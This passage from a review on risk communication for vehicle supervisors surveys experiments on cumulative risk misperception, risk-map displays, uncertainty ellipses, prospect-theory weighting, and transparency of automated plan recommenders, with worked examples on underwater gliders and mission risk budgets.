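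Some interfaces update a risk figure while the vehicle is moving. Bogg and Birrell describe one in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle* that gave remote operators the probability that a vehicle would need their help, but their experiment tested an alert that appeared ten seconds after a vehicle stopped. *Continuous Visual Feedback of Risk for Haptic Lateral Assistance* (2023) added continuous risk feedback to a driver's head-up display. The feedback did not change how much drivers accepted the steering assistance, although their comments suggested that many understood how it worked. They could also see the road, which would have helped them work out what the feedback meant.

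### Small risks taken many times

In the 1970s, few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts reduced injuries. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) argued that drivers thought about one trip at a time. By their estimate, about one trip in 3.5 million ended in a death and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, those figures give a 1% chance of dying in an accident and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

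In the experiment, 41 people read the single-trip figures and 38 read the lifetime figures. Most were students. Only four people in the single-trip group (10%) expected to change how often they wore a seat belt, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear one more. Support for compulsory seat belts or air bags was also higher in the lifetime group, at 78% compared with 54%.

The difference between the groups may be partly due to the arguments they read rather than the probabilities. The single-trip group also read that belts were "just not necessary", while the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". The study recorded whether people expected to wear their belts, not whether they later did.

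Slovic and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives clearer evidence that people neglect low probabilities. Participants in a farm management game could pay $500 per policy to insure against five hazards, each with the same expected loss. Only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm, but 73% insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980. A supervisor with the same habit might ignore a 0.5% risk on each leg of a mission but attend to a 5% risk for the whole mission, even when both figures describe the same plan.

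Doyle (1997) asked people to work out long-term risk for themselves in four studies, which McCloy, Byrne and Johnson-Laird (2010) describe in *Understanding cumulative risk*. In one scenario, a natural hazard had a 0.5% chance of striking a house in any year. Some participants estimated the chance that it would strike at least once over periods ranging from one month to 50 years, and others estimated the chance that it would not strike at all. Doyle also asked about contraceptive failure.

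Many participants were wrong even about whether the chances rise or fall over time. The chance of escaping a hazard can only fall as the years pass, but a quarter of participants did not recognise this for natural hazards, and half did not for contraceptives. Most of those who got this wrong thought the chance would stay at its one-year value or increase. Participants did somewhat better on the chance of being struck at least once, but 16% did not realise that it grows over time for natural hazards, and 28% did not for contraceptives.

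Most of the others did some arithmetic, but almost nobody used the correct method. For the "at least once" question, participants most often multiplied the yearly risk by the number of years. Some ended up with probabilities above 100%, and others gave up on the method when they reached that point. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, likewise found that people tend to add probabilities when they should multiply them.

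The two common errors have very different consequences, as these examples show:

| Repeated risk | If the single figure stays the same | If the risks are simply added | Correct chance of at least one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| House with a 0.5% risk a year, over 50 years | 0.5% | 25% | 22% |
| Driver with a 0.001% risk of disabling injury per trip, over 40,000 trips | 0.001% | 40% | 33% |
| Vehicle with a 5% risk per mission, over 20 missions | 5% | 100% | 64% |

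Adding the individual risks, as planners do when they use Boole's inequality, is a safer mistake than assuming the risk doesn't accumulate. For the house, adding gives an answer about one-eighth too high, while a person who thinks the risk stays at 0.5% underestimates it by a factor of 44.

People also make errors when they start from the chance of success. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked participants for the probability that three independent events would all happen. That probability can't be higher than that of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the participants consistently respected this limit. As a group, they greatly overestimated the chance of all three. A supervisor who combined the chances of success for each leg of a mission in the same way would overestimate the mission's chance of success. However, Fischhoff's combinations were unlikely,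 whereas each leg of a mission is very likely to succeed, so the size of the error could be quite different.

Experience may not correct these mistakes, because a small difference in risk is hard to notice from one attempt to the next. *Bounded Rationality and Risk Strategy in Thermal Soaring*, by Bird, Sazhin and Langelaan, gives an example from crewed glider competitions, where a pilot who finds no rising air has to land early. A pilot who accepts a 1% risk of landing early on every glide has an 86% chance of completing a day of 15 glides, but less than a 50% chance of completing five such days. With a 0.1% risk per glide, the chance of completing all five days is about 93%. The pilot would need many flights to notice the difference between the two risks. These figures come from a model and don't show how well real pilots judge the risk.

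### Giving people the total

The simplest remedy is to calculate the cumulative risk for people. De La Maza, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Cumulative Risk Perception from Judgments and Choices*, studied how people judge the chance of at least one flood over a long period. Participants fell into two groups, one that severely underestimated that chance and another that moderately overestimated it. Those who underestimated it also took more risk when choosing insurance. Judgments and choices improved when the researchers gave participants the probability over the whole relevant period instead of the yearly probability.

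In *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues surveyed people online, randomly assigning them to start with either the judgments or the choices. A split between two groups matters to anyone who tests a risk display, because an average can hide it. If half of the supervisors thought a 5% mission risk was 1% and the other half thought it was 9%, their average answer would be correct, but the first half might approve plans they should refuse and the second might recall vehicles unnecessarily.

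Showing people the total risk of a mission may have little effect if that total is small. The University of Chicago's business school, Chicago Booth, summarises online experiments in which people decided repeatedly whether to buy hypothetical flood insurance. More of them kept buying it when they saw the risk over a long period, even when the insurance became more expensive. But the researchers acknowledge that the method is unlikely to change behaviour much unless the total probability is large enough to get people's attention. Flood risk can become large over 30 years, but a careful mission's total risk may be only 1% or 2%.

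Another approach is to guide people through the calculation. McCloy and colleagues gave 37 people, mostly students at Trinity College Dublin, a set of such problems. In one, 30% of the people in a village catch an infection each year, and participants had to work out how many of 1,000 villagers would escape it for three years. Everyone answered year by year, but only some had questions that directed them to the people who were still uninfected. Their steps were 700 out of 1,000, then 490 out of 700, then 343 out of 490.

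Participants whose questions followed only the uninfected villagers averaged 22 correct answers out of 24, compared with 15.4 for those whose questions kept returning to all 1,000 villagers. Stating the risk as "30 out of every 100" instead of "30%" made no reliable difference. Across both groups, the typical errors resembled those in Doyle's studies. In 19% of attempts, people subtracted the same 300 villagers every year, and in 14% they left the number of uninfected villagers at 700.

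The successful method is similar to how a planner calculates forecast risk, since both count only the cases that have survived so far. Supervisors could be trained to use the same steps by imagining 1,000 vehicles and working out how many are still operating after each leg. The Dublin participants took about 15 minutes to solve three problems, so this would suit a glider pilot preparing a campaign better than a ship's operator facing a collision alert. The study was small, and it used yearly risks of 10% to 30%, far above the risk of a normal leg.

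Listing the parts of a risk can also make people underestimate the total. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) called this the Unlikelihood Effect. In one scenario, people had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some participants also read that seven species of flea each accounted for a small part of that figure, such as 8% or 10%. They judged the infection less likely than participants who saw only the 58% did.

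In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) repeated the experiment with 200 people from the US and the UK and asked them to explain their answers. Most people who saw the list still answered close to 58%, but a minority gave much lower figures, which pulled the average down. Some of them had averaged the small probabilities instead of adding them. The effect was strong among participants who did not mention the 58% in their explanation and absent among those who did.

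If a mission screen lists a 0.5% risk beside each of ten legs, some supervisors might make the same error and conclude that the whole mission has a 0.5% risk. Keeping the total prominent should help, though it did not prevent every mistake in the flea experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the flea species were alternative causes of one infection, whereas the legs of a mission follow one another.

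### A percentage of what?

People can know a percentage exactly and still misunderstand what it measures, as they do with weather forecasts. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) reports a survey that asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast means. To meteorologists, it means that it rains on three out of ten days with conditions like these. New York was the only city where a majority chose this answer. In the European cities, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, followed by rain over 30% of the area.

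Murphy and colleagues had similarly found in *Misinterpretations of Precipitation Probability Forecasts* (1980) that the people they studied were confused about the event in the forecast rather than the probability. In a further experiment, Ingendahl and colleagues asked separately about the chance of infection from one specific flea and from any type of flea. The list of species strongly lowered people's answers about a specific flea but did not affect their answers about any type. Some of the earlier participants may therefore have been answering a different question from the one the researchers intended.

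The label "Mission risk: 5%" also leaves unclear what the 5% refers to. A supervisor could take it to mean that 5% of the route is dangerous, or that the vehicle will spend 5% of its time in danger. A clearer label would be "The vehicle would be lost in about five of 100 missions like this one", with "at most five" in place of "about five" if the 5% is a bound. Professional supervisors have more training than pedestrians and may make fewer of these mistakes. But training could also spread a misunderstanding if the instructor does not know whether the screen shows a bound or an estimate.

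### Twenty missions, each within its bound

The meaning of a risk bound depends as much on the period it covers as on the event it describes. Suppose an organisation sends underwater vehicles on 20 missions, each with a 5% bound on the risk of losing the vehicle. If the missions are independent and each uses its full bound, the chance of losing at least one vehicle is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even though the planner stays within its bound every time. That includes a 38% chance of losing exactly one vehicle and a 26% chance of losing two or more.

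A supervisor approving one of these missions is right to think of the 5% risk, as is the manager who has to replace lost vehicles to think of 64%. Slovic and colleagues describe the same disagreement over seat belts, where a motorist thinks about one trip, a safety official thinks about millions, and each has some reason to consider the other unreasonable. To keep the chance of any loss in the whole series to at most 5%, an organisation would have to set the bound for each mission at about 0.26%.

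The 64% is an upper limit, so the actual chance of losing at least one vehicle may be lower. If the risk of each mission were 1%, that chance would be 18%. The 64% also assumes that losses are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that all 20 vehicles share a design fault that would sink them on any mission, and nothing else can go wrong. The chance of losing at least one is then only 5%, but if the fault exists and the organisation keeps launching, it will lose all 20. The average number of losses is one, the same as with an independent 5% risk on each mission. A manager who saw only the chance of at least one loss would think the shared fault was a much smaller problem.

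### How a running total could mislead

Treating a low reading as proof of safety has more evidence behind it than any other way a supervisor might misread a running total. Many players in the farm game left themselves exposed to a ruinous loss when its probability was 0.2%, and few people in the seat belt study responded to the single-trip figures. Both results show people neglecting a small risk, though not necessarily believing that it was zero.

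The evidence that supervisors might mistake the remaining budget for a forecast is indirect. The weather surveys show that people can know the correct number but misunderstand what it measures. It is unknown how often working supervisors would make this mistake with a remaining budget.

Supervisors might see used risk as damage already done, though this is conjecture. The idea is plausible because a used-risk indicator resembles a fuel gauge, and fuel does run out. But a vehicle that has used 4 percentage points of a 5% risk budget may be in the same condition as when it left. A supervisor who assumed it was damaged might recall a healthy vehicle for inspection. Bird and colleagues warn competition pilots against a related belief, that after surviving several gambles they should fly very cautiously to "replenish" their luck. They offer this as advice and did not measure how many pilots think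 this way.

There is also no direct evidence that supervisors would treat unused risk budget as something to use up, although isee's truck planner is designed to do this by carrying unused budget to the next destination. Using it can be sensible. Bird and colleagues suggest that a pilot with only two days of a contest left might accept a risk of 0.5% or 1% per glide instead of 0.1%, because fewer glides remain and taking more risk can increase speed. But staying within the budget doesn't mean that no risk has been added. If a vehicle has a remaining budget of 2.5% and a forecast risk of 1%, a detour that adds 1.5 percentage points stays within the budget but makes losing the vehicle two and a half times as likely, so the supervisor needs a reason for the detour that justifies the extra risk.

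A supervisor might also treat the bound as a target and reject a plan with a 1% risk as too cautious because the bound is 5%. This is conjecture too, but p-Sulu's optimised plans usually come close to their bounds, so a supervisor used to them might see 5% as the normal risk of a good plan. If the supervisor then raised the risk of each of the 20 missions from 1% to the 5% bound, the chance of at least one loss would rise from 18% to 64%, and the screen would still show every mission as within its bound.

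## Does the way risk is displayed change the route people choose?

A supervisor who misreads a risk figure may still choose the same route as one who reads it correctly, so researchers have to record people's choices to find out whether a display affects what a vehicle does. They have done this using maps of the seabed, floods and enemy submarines, mostly with students as participants.

### Drawing paths over an uncertain seabed

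*Perceiving uncertainty* (2026), a pilot study, is the experiment closest to the work of an underwater vehicle's supervisor. Its 18 participants completed 108 trials in which they drew paths over a contour map while avoiding marine dangers. The contours showed how uncertain the seabed data were, and the data came from field trials of prototype vehicles.

The researchers mapped the uncertainty with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth surface to scattered measurements and estimates the uncertainty at every point. The uncertainty is usually small near a measurement and grows with distance from it. It also depends on the variance, a setting for how much the seabed could plausibly rise and fall. A higher variance makes unsurveyed areas look more uncertain, even with the same measurements. The researchers changed settings like this one and recorded how often people redrew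 their paths.

Raising the contour setting lowered the rate of redrawing, but along a shallow U-shaped curve, so a higher setting was not always better. With variance, people redrew most at moderate values and less at low or high ones. The researchers still concluded that moderate variance reduced ambiguity and improved performance. That conclusion could fit the redrawing results if people redrew because they had noticed a better path. But people also redraw when a map confuses them, so the rate of redrawing alone does not show which map is better.

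Participants also tolerated less risk in more complex environments. If working supervisors do the same, one who accepts a 2% risk over an open plain might reject the same risk among many obstacles. That could be sensible, because more can go wrong in a crowded area that the planner has not modelled.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of the map. An AI agent also tried to make participants doubt how well they had done on each trial, and that doubt could have led to redrawing too. The agent had one of three faces that differed in realism, and its appearance affected participants' trust. With 18 participants and several things changing at once, the curves are best treated as hypotheses for a larger study.

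### Planning a route through a flood

*Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning* (Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues, 2019) measured the risk of each chosen route directly. Fifty-eight university students with no training in mapmaking planned routes on a computer to deliver emergency supplies across a flooded city. Each student planned 48 routes and earned 20 Australian cents for every route that turned out to be open. The maps showed each road's chance of flooding in one of six ways, such as darker shades of red or larger warning signs.

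The students had to combine the risks of the roads by eye. In an example from the paper, a 240 m route through a high-risk zone has a 43% chance of a blockage, while a 575 m route through a lower-risk zone has a 57% chance. The longer route has a lower risk per 100 m, about 14% compared with 21%, but it is long enough that its total risk is higher. Someone who only avoided the darkest colour would therefore choose the route more likely to be blocked.

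| Display of flood risk | Average risk of chosen routes | Median time to decide | Blocked routes, out of 464 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker red | 49.5% | 16.6 s | 217 |
| Larger blue circles | 49.4% | 18.3 s | 220 |
| Darker blue | 48.4% | 15.4 s | 238 |
| Sketchier red lines | 47.7% | 18.8 s | 225 |
| Larger warning signs | 47.3% | 19.6 s | 218 |
| Coarser blue stripes | 46.5% | 21.2 s | 234 |

The display changed the risk that students took by at most three percentage points. The street plan made a bigger difference. Routes through a city with a grid of streets had an average risk of 42.9%, compared with 53.3% in a city with streets radiating from a centre. Cheong and colleagues think the radial city was harder because its roads varied more in length, though it may also have had fewer safe routes.

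Students liked the shades of blue and red best and decided fastest with them, but took less risk with the stripes and warning signs. The researchers suggest that symbols that take more effort to read make people look more carefully. This is plausible, but the link between speed and risk is based on six averages, one for each display, and is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The evidence is too weak to justify making a ship's collision display harder to read.

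Students took the most risk with the red maps but, by luck, had the fewest blockages with them. A trial that compared two risk displays only by counting lost vehicles could therefore make the worse one look better, especially as losses are much rarer than blocked roads were in this experiment. Calculating the risk of each route that a supervisor approves gives a more reliable comparison.

The choice of display may matter more when time is short. In an earlier experiment that Cheong and colleagues describe, people decided whether to stay or leave when a wildfire threatened. With enough time and no distractions, they did about equally well with a written description and with five kinds of map. Under time pressure, they did better with a map in several hues than with one in shades of a single colour. A glider pilot preparing the next day's dives may therefore be less affected by the choice of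 colours than a ship's operator with a minute to override a turn.

### Locating another submarine

In Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues' *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2013), fifteen US submarine officers, all instructors at the Navy's submarine school, had to decide when they knew another vessel's position well enough to hit it with a torpedo. Passive sonar, which only picks up sounds, gives the direction of a vessel but not its distance, course or speed. The officers could manoeuvre their own simulated submarine to improve the estimate, but waiting too long risked detection.

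Each officer completed one scenario with a table of likely solutions and another with the uncertainty drawn on maps and plots. The probability of a hit was 80% with the drawings and 62% with the table. Only the eight officers who taught subjects such as navigation benefited from the drawings. Their hit rate with the drawings was 75%, close to the 84% of the seven specialists in the relevant tactics, for whom the display made no difference.

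Kirschenbaum and colleagues think the drawings saved mental work, because an officer with a table has to picture the possible positions without help. The officers' remarks as they worked support this. With the table, 31% of the remarks contained a conclusion or projection not shown on the screen, compared with 27% with the drawings. But the drawings also covered every possible solution, while the table listed only the most likely ones, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra information. For vehicle supervision, the result suggests that new pilots may have a greater need than experienced ones for a drawing of where the vehicle could be.

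Such drawings often use an ellipse that contains the true position with a stated probability. If the position follows a bell curve in both directions, the distance from the centre to the edge, in standard deviations, is:

k = √(−2 ln(1 − P))

Suppose a glider's expected surfacing point has a standard deviation of 200 m in every direction, so the uncertainty ellipse is a circle. The circle with a 50% probability of containing the glider's position has a radius of 235 m. The 95% circle has a radius of 490 m, and the 99% circle 607 m. A rock 400 m from the centre is outside the 50% circle but inside the 95% circle. A pilot who treats the edge of the circle as the limit of where the glider could surface would ignore the rock if shown the 50% circle and avoid it if shown the 95% circle, although the estimate is the same.

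Brolese (2005), in *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments*, asked 24 undergraduates to decide when to fire at an enemy submarine and to estimate the nearest and farthest it could be. They worked with a plain dot, a table, and ellipses covering 50%, 75%, 95% or 99% of the probability. Most measures of performance hardly differed between the displays, but the distance estimates did. The 95% and 99% ellipses gave the best combination of narrow bounds and success in containing the true distance.

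This is a reason to prefer large ellipses when a supervisor needs to know how far off course a vehicle might be. But a large ellipse does not show the chance of a collision, because a single outline does not indicate where inside it the vehicle is most likely to be.

### Why people depart from expected risk

Even with a clear display, a supervisor has to weigh danger against time. In *Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments*, Suresh, Taylor and colleagues (2023) studied this trade-off with 82 people connected to a university, mostly in engineering and with an average age of about 26. Participants imagined shopping for a delivery service during the Covid-19 pandemic and chose between three paths to the milk. The safest took 20 minutes, the riskiest took five, and the third took ten. For each path, they saw how many sick people they might meet, how sick those people were and how likely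 each was to cough on them.

The researchers compared people's choices in nine trials with three models. Expected risk is calculated in the same way as expected loss. Conditional value at risk concentrates on the worst outcomes, so it describes a more cautious person. Cumulative prospect theory comes from behavioural economics and allows for people distorting both outcomes and probabilities.

According to prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, such as what they expected. Losses usually matter more to them than gains of the same size. Suppose a safer route would let an underwater vehicle collect 15 samples. A supervisor who expected 20 would see a loss of five, while one who expected ten would see a gain of five. If losses count double, the loss of five matters as much to the first supervisor as a gain of ten would. A planner might therefore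 influence the choice by showing its fastest or most productive plan first, though none of these experiments tested that.

People also treat probabilities as if they were larger or smaller than they are. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, give the formula for the weight of a probability p of a loss:

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

δ ranges from 0 to 1 and differs between people. When it is 1, the weight equals the probability. Smaller values give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. With δ at 0.7, for example, a 2% risk has a weight of about 6%, and a 95% risk has a weight of 86%.

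This distortion can change a route. Suppose a glider pilot considers losing the vehicle as bad as losing 100 days of data, and can either approve a dive with a 2% risk of losing the vehicle or take a detour that loses three days of data. The expected loss from the dive is two days, so a planner that minimises expected loss chooses the dive. A pilot who understands the 2% correctly but gives it a weight of 6% sees the dive as a loss of six days and prefers the detour.

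In the shopping experiment, Suresh and colleagues scored the safest path as 0, the middle one as 0.5 and the riskiest as 1, then measured how far people's choices were from those of three models. The average gap was 0.4 for expected risk, 0.3 for conditional value at risk and 0.2 for prospect theory. No participant followed expected risk in all nine trials.

However, the comparison favoured prospect theory from the start, because it could not have scored worse than the other models whatever people chose. The researchers worked out three patterns of choices: one that followed expected risk, one that was averse to risk and one that was insensitive to it. Prospect theory can reproduce all three, so its score for each person was the smallest of the three gaps between that person's choices and the patterns. Conditional value at risk received the smaller of two gaps, and expected risk had only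 one. On its own, the insensitive pattern had an average gap of about 0.3, which was no better than the averse pattern's.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that people differ and that expected risk describes their choices badly, but it is much weaker evidence for the particular curve in the formula. A stricter test would fit each model to some of a person's choices and use it to predict the rest. The farm game described by Slovic and colleagues is also a reason not to apply the curve everywhere, since most players left a 0.2% chance of ruin uninsured. People who gave extra weight to that probability should have been keen to buy the insurance.

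Scores on a standard risk-taking questionnaire were also unrelated to the paths people chose. When Suresh and colleagues asked participants what had mattered in their choices, they gave risk an average weight of 59% and time 41%, but they had leaned towards the faster, riskier paths. An organisation that wants to know what risk its supervisors accept would learn more from the plans they approve than from a questionnaire.

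### Percentages, frequencies, words and dots

A planner could show the same 2% risk as a percentage, as "two dives in 100", as "unlikely", or as 100 dots, two of them on a hazard. No experiment appears to have compared all four formats with people supervising vehicles, but decision experiments have compared some of them.

Kwon and colleagues tested risk presented as percentages and frequencies with 30 people in the US, recruited online. Participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would pay a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a smaller penalty for returning the car late. Some questions gave a 5% chance of a red light. In others, participants read that the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars, which is the same proportion. Other questions gave no figure.

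In every format, more people chose to stop than to accelerate, even at a 5% risk, when accelerating was the better choice on average. Stating the risk as a frequency did not remove this caution, and it made no reliable difference to the arithmetic in the Dublin experiment by McCloy and colleagues. However, everyone in the driving study answered the questions without a figure first and those with the percentage last, so practice could have hidden a small difference between the formats.

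In an earlier submarine experiment by Kirschenbaum and Arruda (1994), which Brolese summarises, experienced officers estimated the distance to a target more accurately when they saw the uncertainty as an ellipse than when they read a verbal description. The experiment tested estimates of position, where a picture has an obvious advantage. A word such as "unlikely" is also a problem when the decision depends on a limit, because one supervisor may take it to mean 2% and another 20%.

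Adding words to a picture can also make it less useful. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian military, describes a target-identification task in which people performed worse when a symbol for uncertainty also carried a written confidence level. The review suggests the combination may have overloaded them. People still need labels for figures they could confuse, such as a risk bound and a forecast, but repeating the same information in two forms may be unhelpful.

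Chung and Wark also found that animated displays generally led to worse decisions than still ones. Kirschenbaum and colleagues cite an exception. When people had to predict when a ship would reach a pier, an animation that moved faster as uncertainty grew helped under the most difficult conditions, while spatial and numerical displays did not. Kirschenbaum and colleagues argue that a display should take the same form as the decision. On that view, a supervisor choosing a path needs to see uncertainty on the map, while one deciding whether to launch at all may do better with a single probability.

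Dots can show both how likely a hazard is and where it lies. The glider simulator by Darvariu and colleagues already produces a cloud of possible surfacing points, and a screen could draw 100 of them. If two lay inside a wind farm, the pilot would see a 2% risk and which way to move the dive. Very small risks need more dots, though. If the true risk is 0.5% and the planner draws 100 random points, there is a 61% chance that none lands on the hazard. The pilot would see a clear map and might conclude that the dive was safe. With 1,000 points, about five would land there, but the screen would be more crowded.

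### Does showing uncertainty make people doubt the map?

*The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2026) found that people trusted maps less when the maps showed uncertainty, contrary to what designers often expect. In the study, 161 people in the US rated maps of subjects such as crime, health and housing. One group saw sharp circles whose size showed the figure for each state. The other group saw circles of the same sizes, blurred more where the estimate was supposedly less certain.

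The odds of a higher trust rating were 63% lower in the group that saw the blurred circles, and trust fell further as uncertainty on the map increased. Trust in maps where most states had low uncertainty did not differ reliably from trust in the ordinary maps. The blur mainly lowered ratings for words such as "accurate" and "correct", and had no reliable effect on whether people called a map "honest" or "fair".

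In ASU News' *Showing uncertainty should build trust* (2026), Srivastava calls showing uncertainty a dilemma because communicators who do it lose trust and gain nothing in return. But a vehicle's supervisor can use that information. If the chart of a slope comes from a few old soundings, the pilot should trust it less and leave a larger margin. If the display hid the uncertainty, the pilot might keep trusting it and lose the glider.

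It would be harmful if people's doubt about the poorly surveyed slope made them doubt the well-surveyed plain beside it. The ratings cannot show whether this happened, because participants rated each map as a whole and every map with blurred circles mixed levels of uncertainty. Participants also made no decisions with the maps, and the researchers had assigned the uncertainty levels at random within set proportions, so there was no correct amount of doubt.

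Srivastava and colleagues describe an experiment by Joslyn and colleagues in which people took better precautions when a weather forecast gave a range instead of a single value, and remained willing to use that kind of forecast again. Whether showing uncertainty also helps supervisors judge an automated planner's advice is a separate question, because they must decide how far to rely on the planner as well as on the chart.

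### Choosing between low, medium and high

Supervisors may also set how much risk a planner can take, and some interfaces give them very few options. One example is RESCHU, a simulator that researchers use to study the control of several unmanned vehicles. *Eye-Tracking Metrics for Task-Based Supervisory Control* (Peters, Surana and Bertuccelli, 2015) describes a version in which the operator searches camera images for targets while four or eight vehicles travel between tasks. Hazard areas appear and disappear on the map and damage any vehicle that crosses them.

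The operator changes the vehicles' paths by setting the damage tolerance to low, medium or high and pressing a button, but cannot steer a vehicle around a hazard. The software then calculates new arrival times, and the operator can accept the new plan. The operator can therefore see how long a plan will take, but the software gives no probability of damage for any of the three settings.

Labelling risk only as "low", "medium" or "high" can hide how much a change in the risk bound affects a route's cost. In one simulated room, p-Sulu took either a narrow gap or a long detour, depending on the bound. If "low" stood for a bound of 0.1%, "medium" for 1% and "high" for 10%, moving from medium to low would reduce the permitted risk by nine-tenths and raise the cost by only about 5%, which most supervisors would probably accept if they knew the figures. Moving from medium to high would reduce the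 cost by two-thirds.

A supervisor willing to accept a 3% risk would have no suitable setting. Medium would send the vehicle on the detour even if the planner could get it through the gap at 3% risk, and high would permit more than three times the risk the supervisor wanted. It is also unclear from the words whether the limit applies to each vehicle or to the whole group. If medium meant 1% for each of eight vehicles with independent risks, the chance of damage to at least one could be as high as 7.7%.

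Researchers also can't tell how much risk an operator has in mind when choosing medium. One operator may mean a 1% risk and another 10%, and an operator may also pick medium simply because it is in the middle.

Three settings are, however, quicker to use. Peters and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two operators during ten-minute missions, and neither looked often at the panel with the tolerance setting. One spent 69% of the time looking at the search images and only 1.4% at that panel. Two people are too few to show how operators normally behave, and the study was about screen layout. But an operator this busy would have little time to adjust a precise percentage.

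An interface could show the consequences of each setting and still keep most of that speed. *Risk-Averse Planning and Plan Assessment for Marine Robots* (2024) describes a method for underwater vehicles that generates plans with different levels of caution and evaluates their risk in a realistic simulation. The interface could show three such plans side by side, each with its route, arrival time and estimated risk. The operator would still make a single choice, but on the p-Sulu course would see that the safest route is hardly less efficient than the next one.

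## Does showing uncertainty help supervisors judge a proposed plan?

When Srivastava and colleagues blurred the symbols on maps to show uncertainty, people trusted the maps less. Doubt only helps supervisors if they doubt the plans that deserve it. Researchers test this by having a system recommend plans, some of them deliberately wrong, and recording which ones people accept. Most of these experiments added the system's reasoning or confidence to the display rather than the plan's danger, and many participants were students.

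### Why agreement is a poor measure

A correct acceptance means approving a plan the system was right to recommend, and a correct rejection means refusing one it was wrong to recommend. "Wrong" usually means that another option scored better on the researchers' criteria, so a wrong plan isn't necessarily dangerous.

Suppose a planner recommends the same 100 plans to four supervisors, and 20 of the plans are wrong:

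| Supervisor | Right plans accepted, out of 80 | Wrong plans rejected, out of 20 | Agreement with planner | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| B | 64 | 4 | 80% | 68% |
| C | 72 | 12 | 80% | 84% |
| D | 76 | 9 | 87% | 85% |

B and C agree with the planner equally often, but B accepts 80% of both the right plans and the wrong ones, so B cannot tell them apart. B's agreement rate also matches the planner's 80% reliability, and some researchers treat such a match as a sign of good calibration.

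Researchers often separate a person's ability to tell right plans from wrong ones from their general tendency to agree. If H is the share of right plans that a person accepts and F is the share of wrong plans that they accept, the two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is 1.28. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree. B has a d′ of 0. C and D both have a d′ of about 1.5, but c is −0.5 for C and −0.9 for D. D makes slightly more correct decisions than C but accepts 11 wrong plans, three more than C. If a wrong acceptance can lose the vehicle and a wrong rejection wastes an hour, C is the better supervisor.

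Laboratory systems also propose wrong plans far more often than a good planner should. If only 10 plans in 1,000 were wrong, C would reject six of them along with 99 right ones, so 94% of the rejections would be mistaken. A supervisor who learns this has a good reason to stop objecting. An experiment in which a fifth of the plans are wrong will not give supervisors as strong a reason to stop.

### Showing the reasoning for several vehicles

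Many of the experiments follow a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) set out for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. The model has a level of transparency for each of these. Level 1 shows the system's goals and proposed action, Level 2 adds the reasons, and Level 3 adds the expected outcome. For an underwater glider, the three levels might show a proposed heading, a note that this heading avoids a strong current, and a cloud of points where the glider could surface.

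Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) compared three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each level, and in three of the eight the first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

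Performance and trust rose with the level of transparency, while workload and response time did not. This result is encouraging, but the fullest display showed both the agent's reasoning and uncertainty about the environment, so either could have produced the improvement.

In a later study, *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020), participants defended a base with a team of unmanned vehicles. One display showed the proposed routes on a map, another added the agent's reasoning, and a third also added the uncertainties in the plans. With the more transparent displays, participants performed better and their trust matched the agent's actual performance more closely, but they took longer to respond. Since the improvement applies to the more transparent displays in general, it is stronger evidence for explaining a plan than for showing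 its uncertainty.

*Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* by Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), an earlier paper on two such studies, reported that transparency improved performance, usability and trust overall, but that showing uncertainty may have reduced usability and trust. A trust questionnaire cannot show whether people also started to refuse good plans.

### Better at accepting, no better at rejecting

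A research group at the University of Western Australia has used the same task in a long series of experiments, so the results can show which kind of decision improves. For each mission, participants choose between two unmanned vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel and how easily others could spot the vehicle, and adjusting for conditions such as rain along the route. A decision aid called the Recommender proposes one of the vehicles as Plan A.

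The basic display shows how much weight the Recommender gave to each criterion. The fuller one adds bar graphs showing how the Recommender calculated each vehicle's score. When the Recommender leaves out a condition, the symbol for that condition is missing from the graph, so a careful participant can find the mistake. The researchers also included some mistakes that left the recommendation correct, to stop participants from rejecting a plan as soon as they noticed any error.

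*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 73 students used a Recommender that was right 80% of the time. They accepted 92% of its correct recommendations with the fuller display and 88% with the basic one. But they were no better at rejecting wrong recommendations with the fuller display, and they tended to agree more overall, so the increase may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement.

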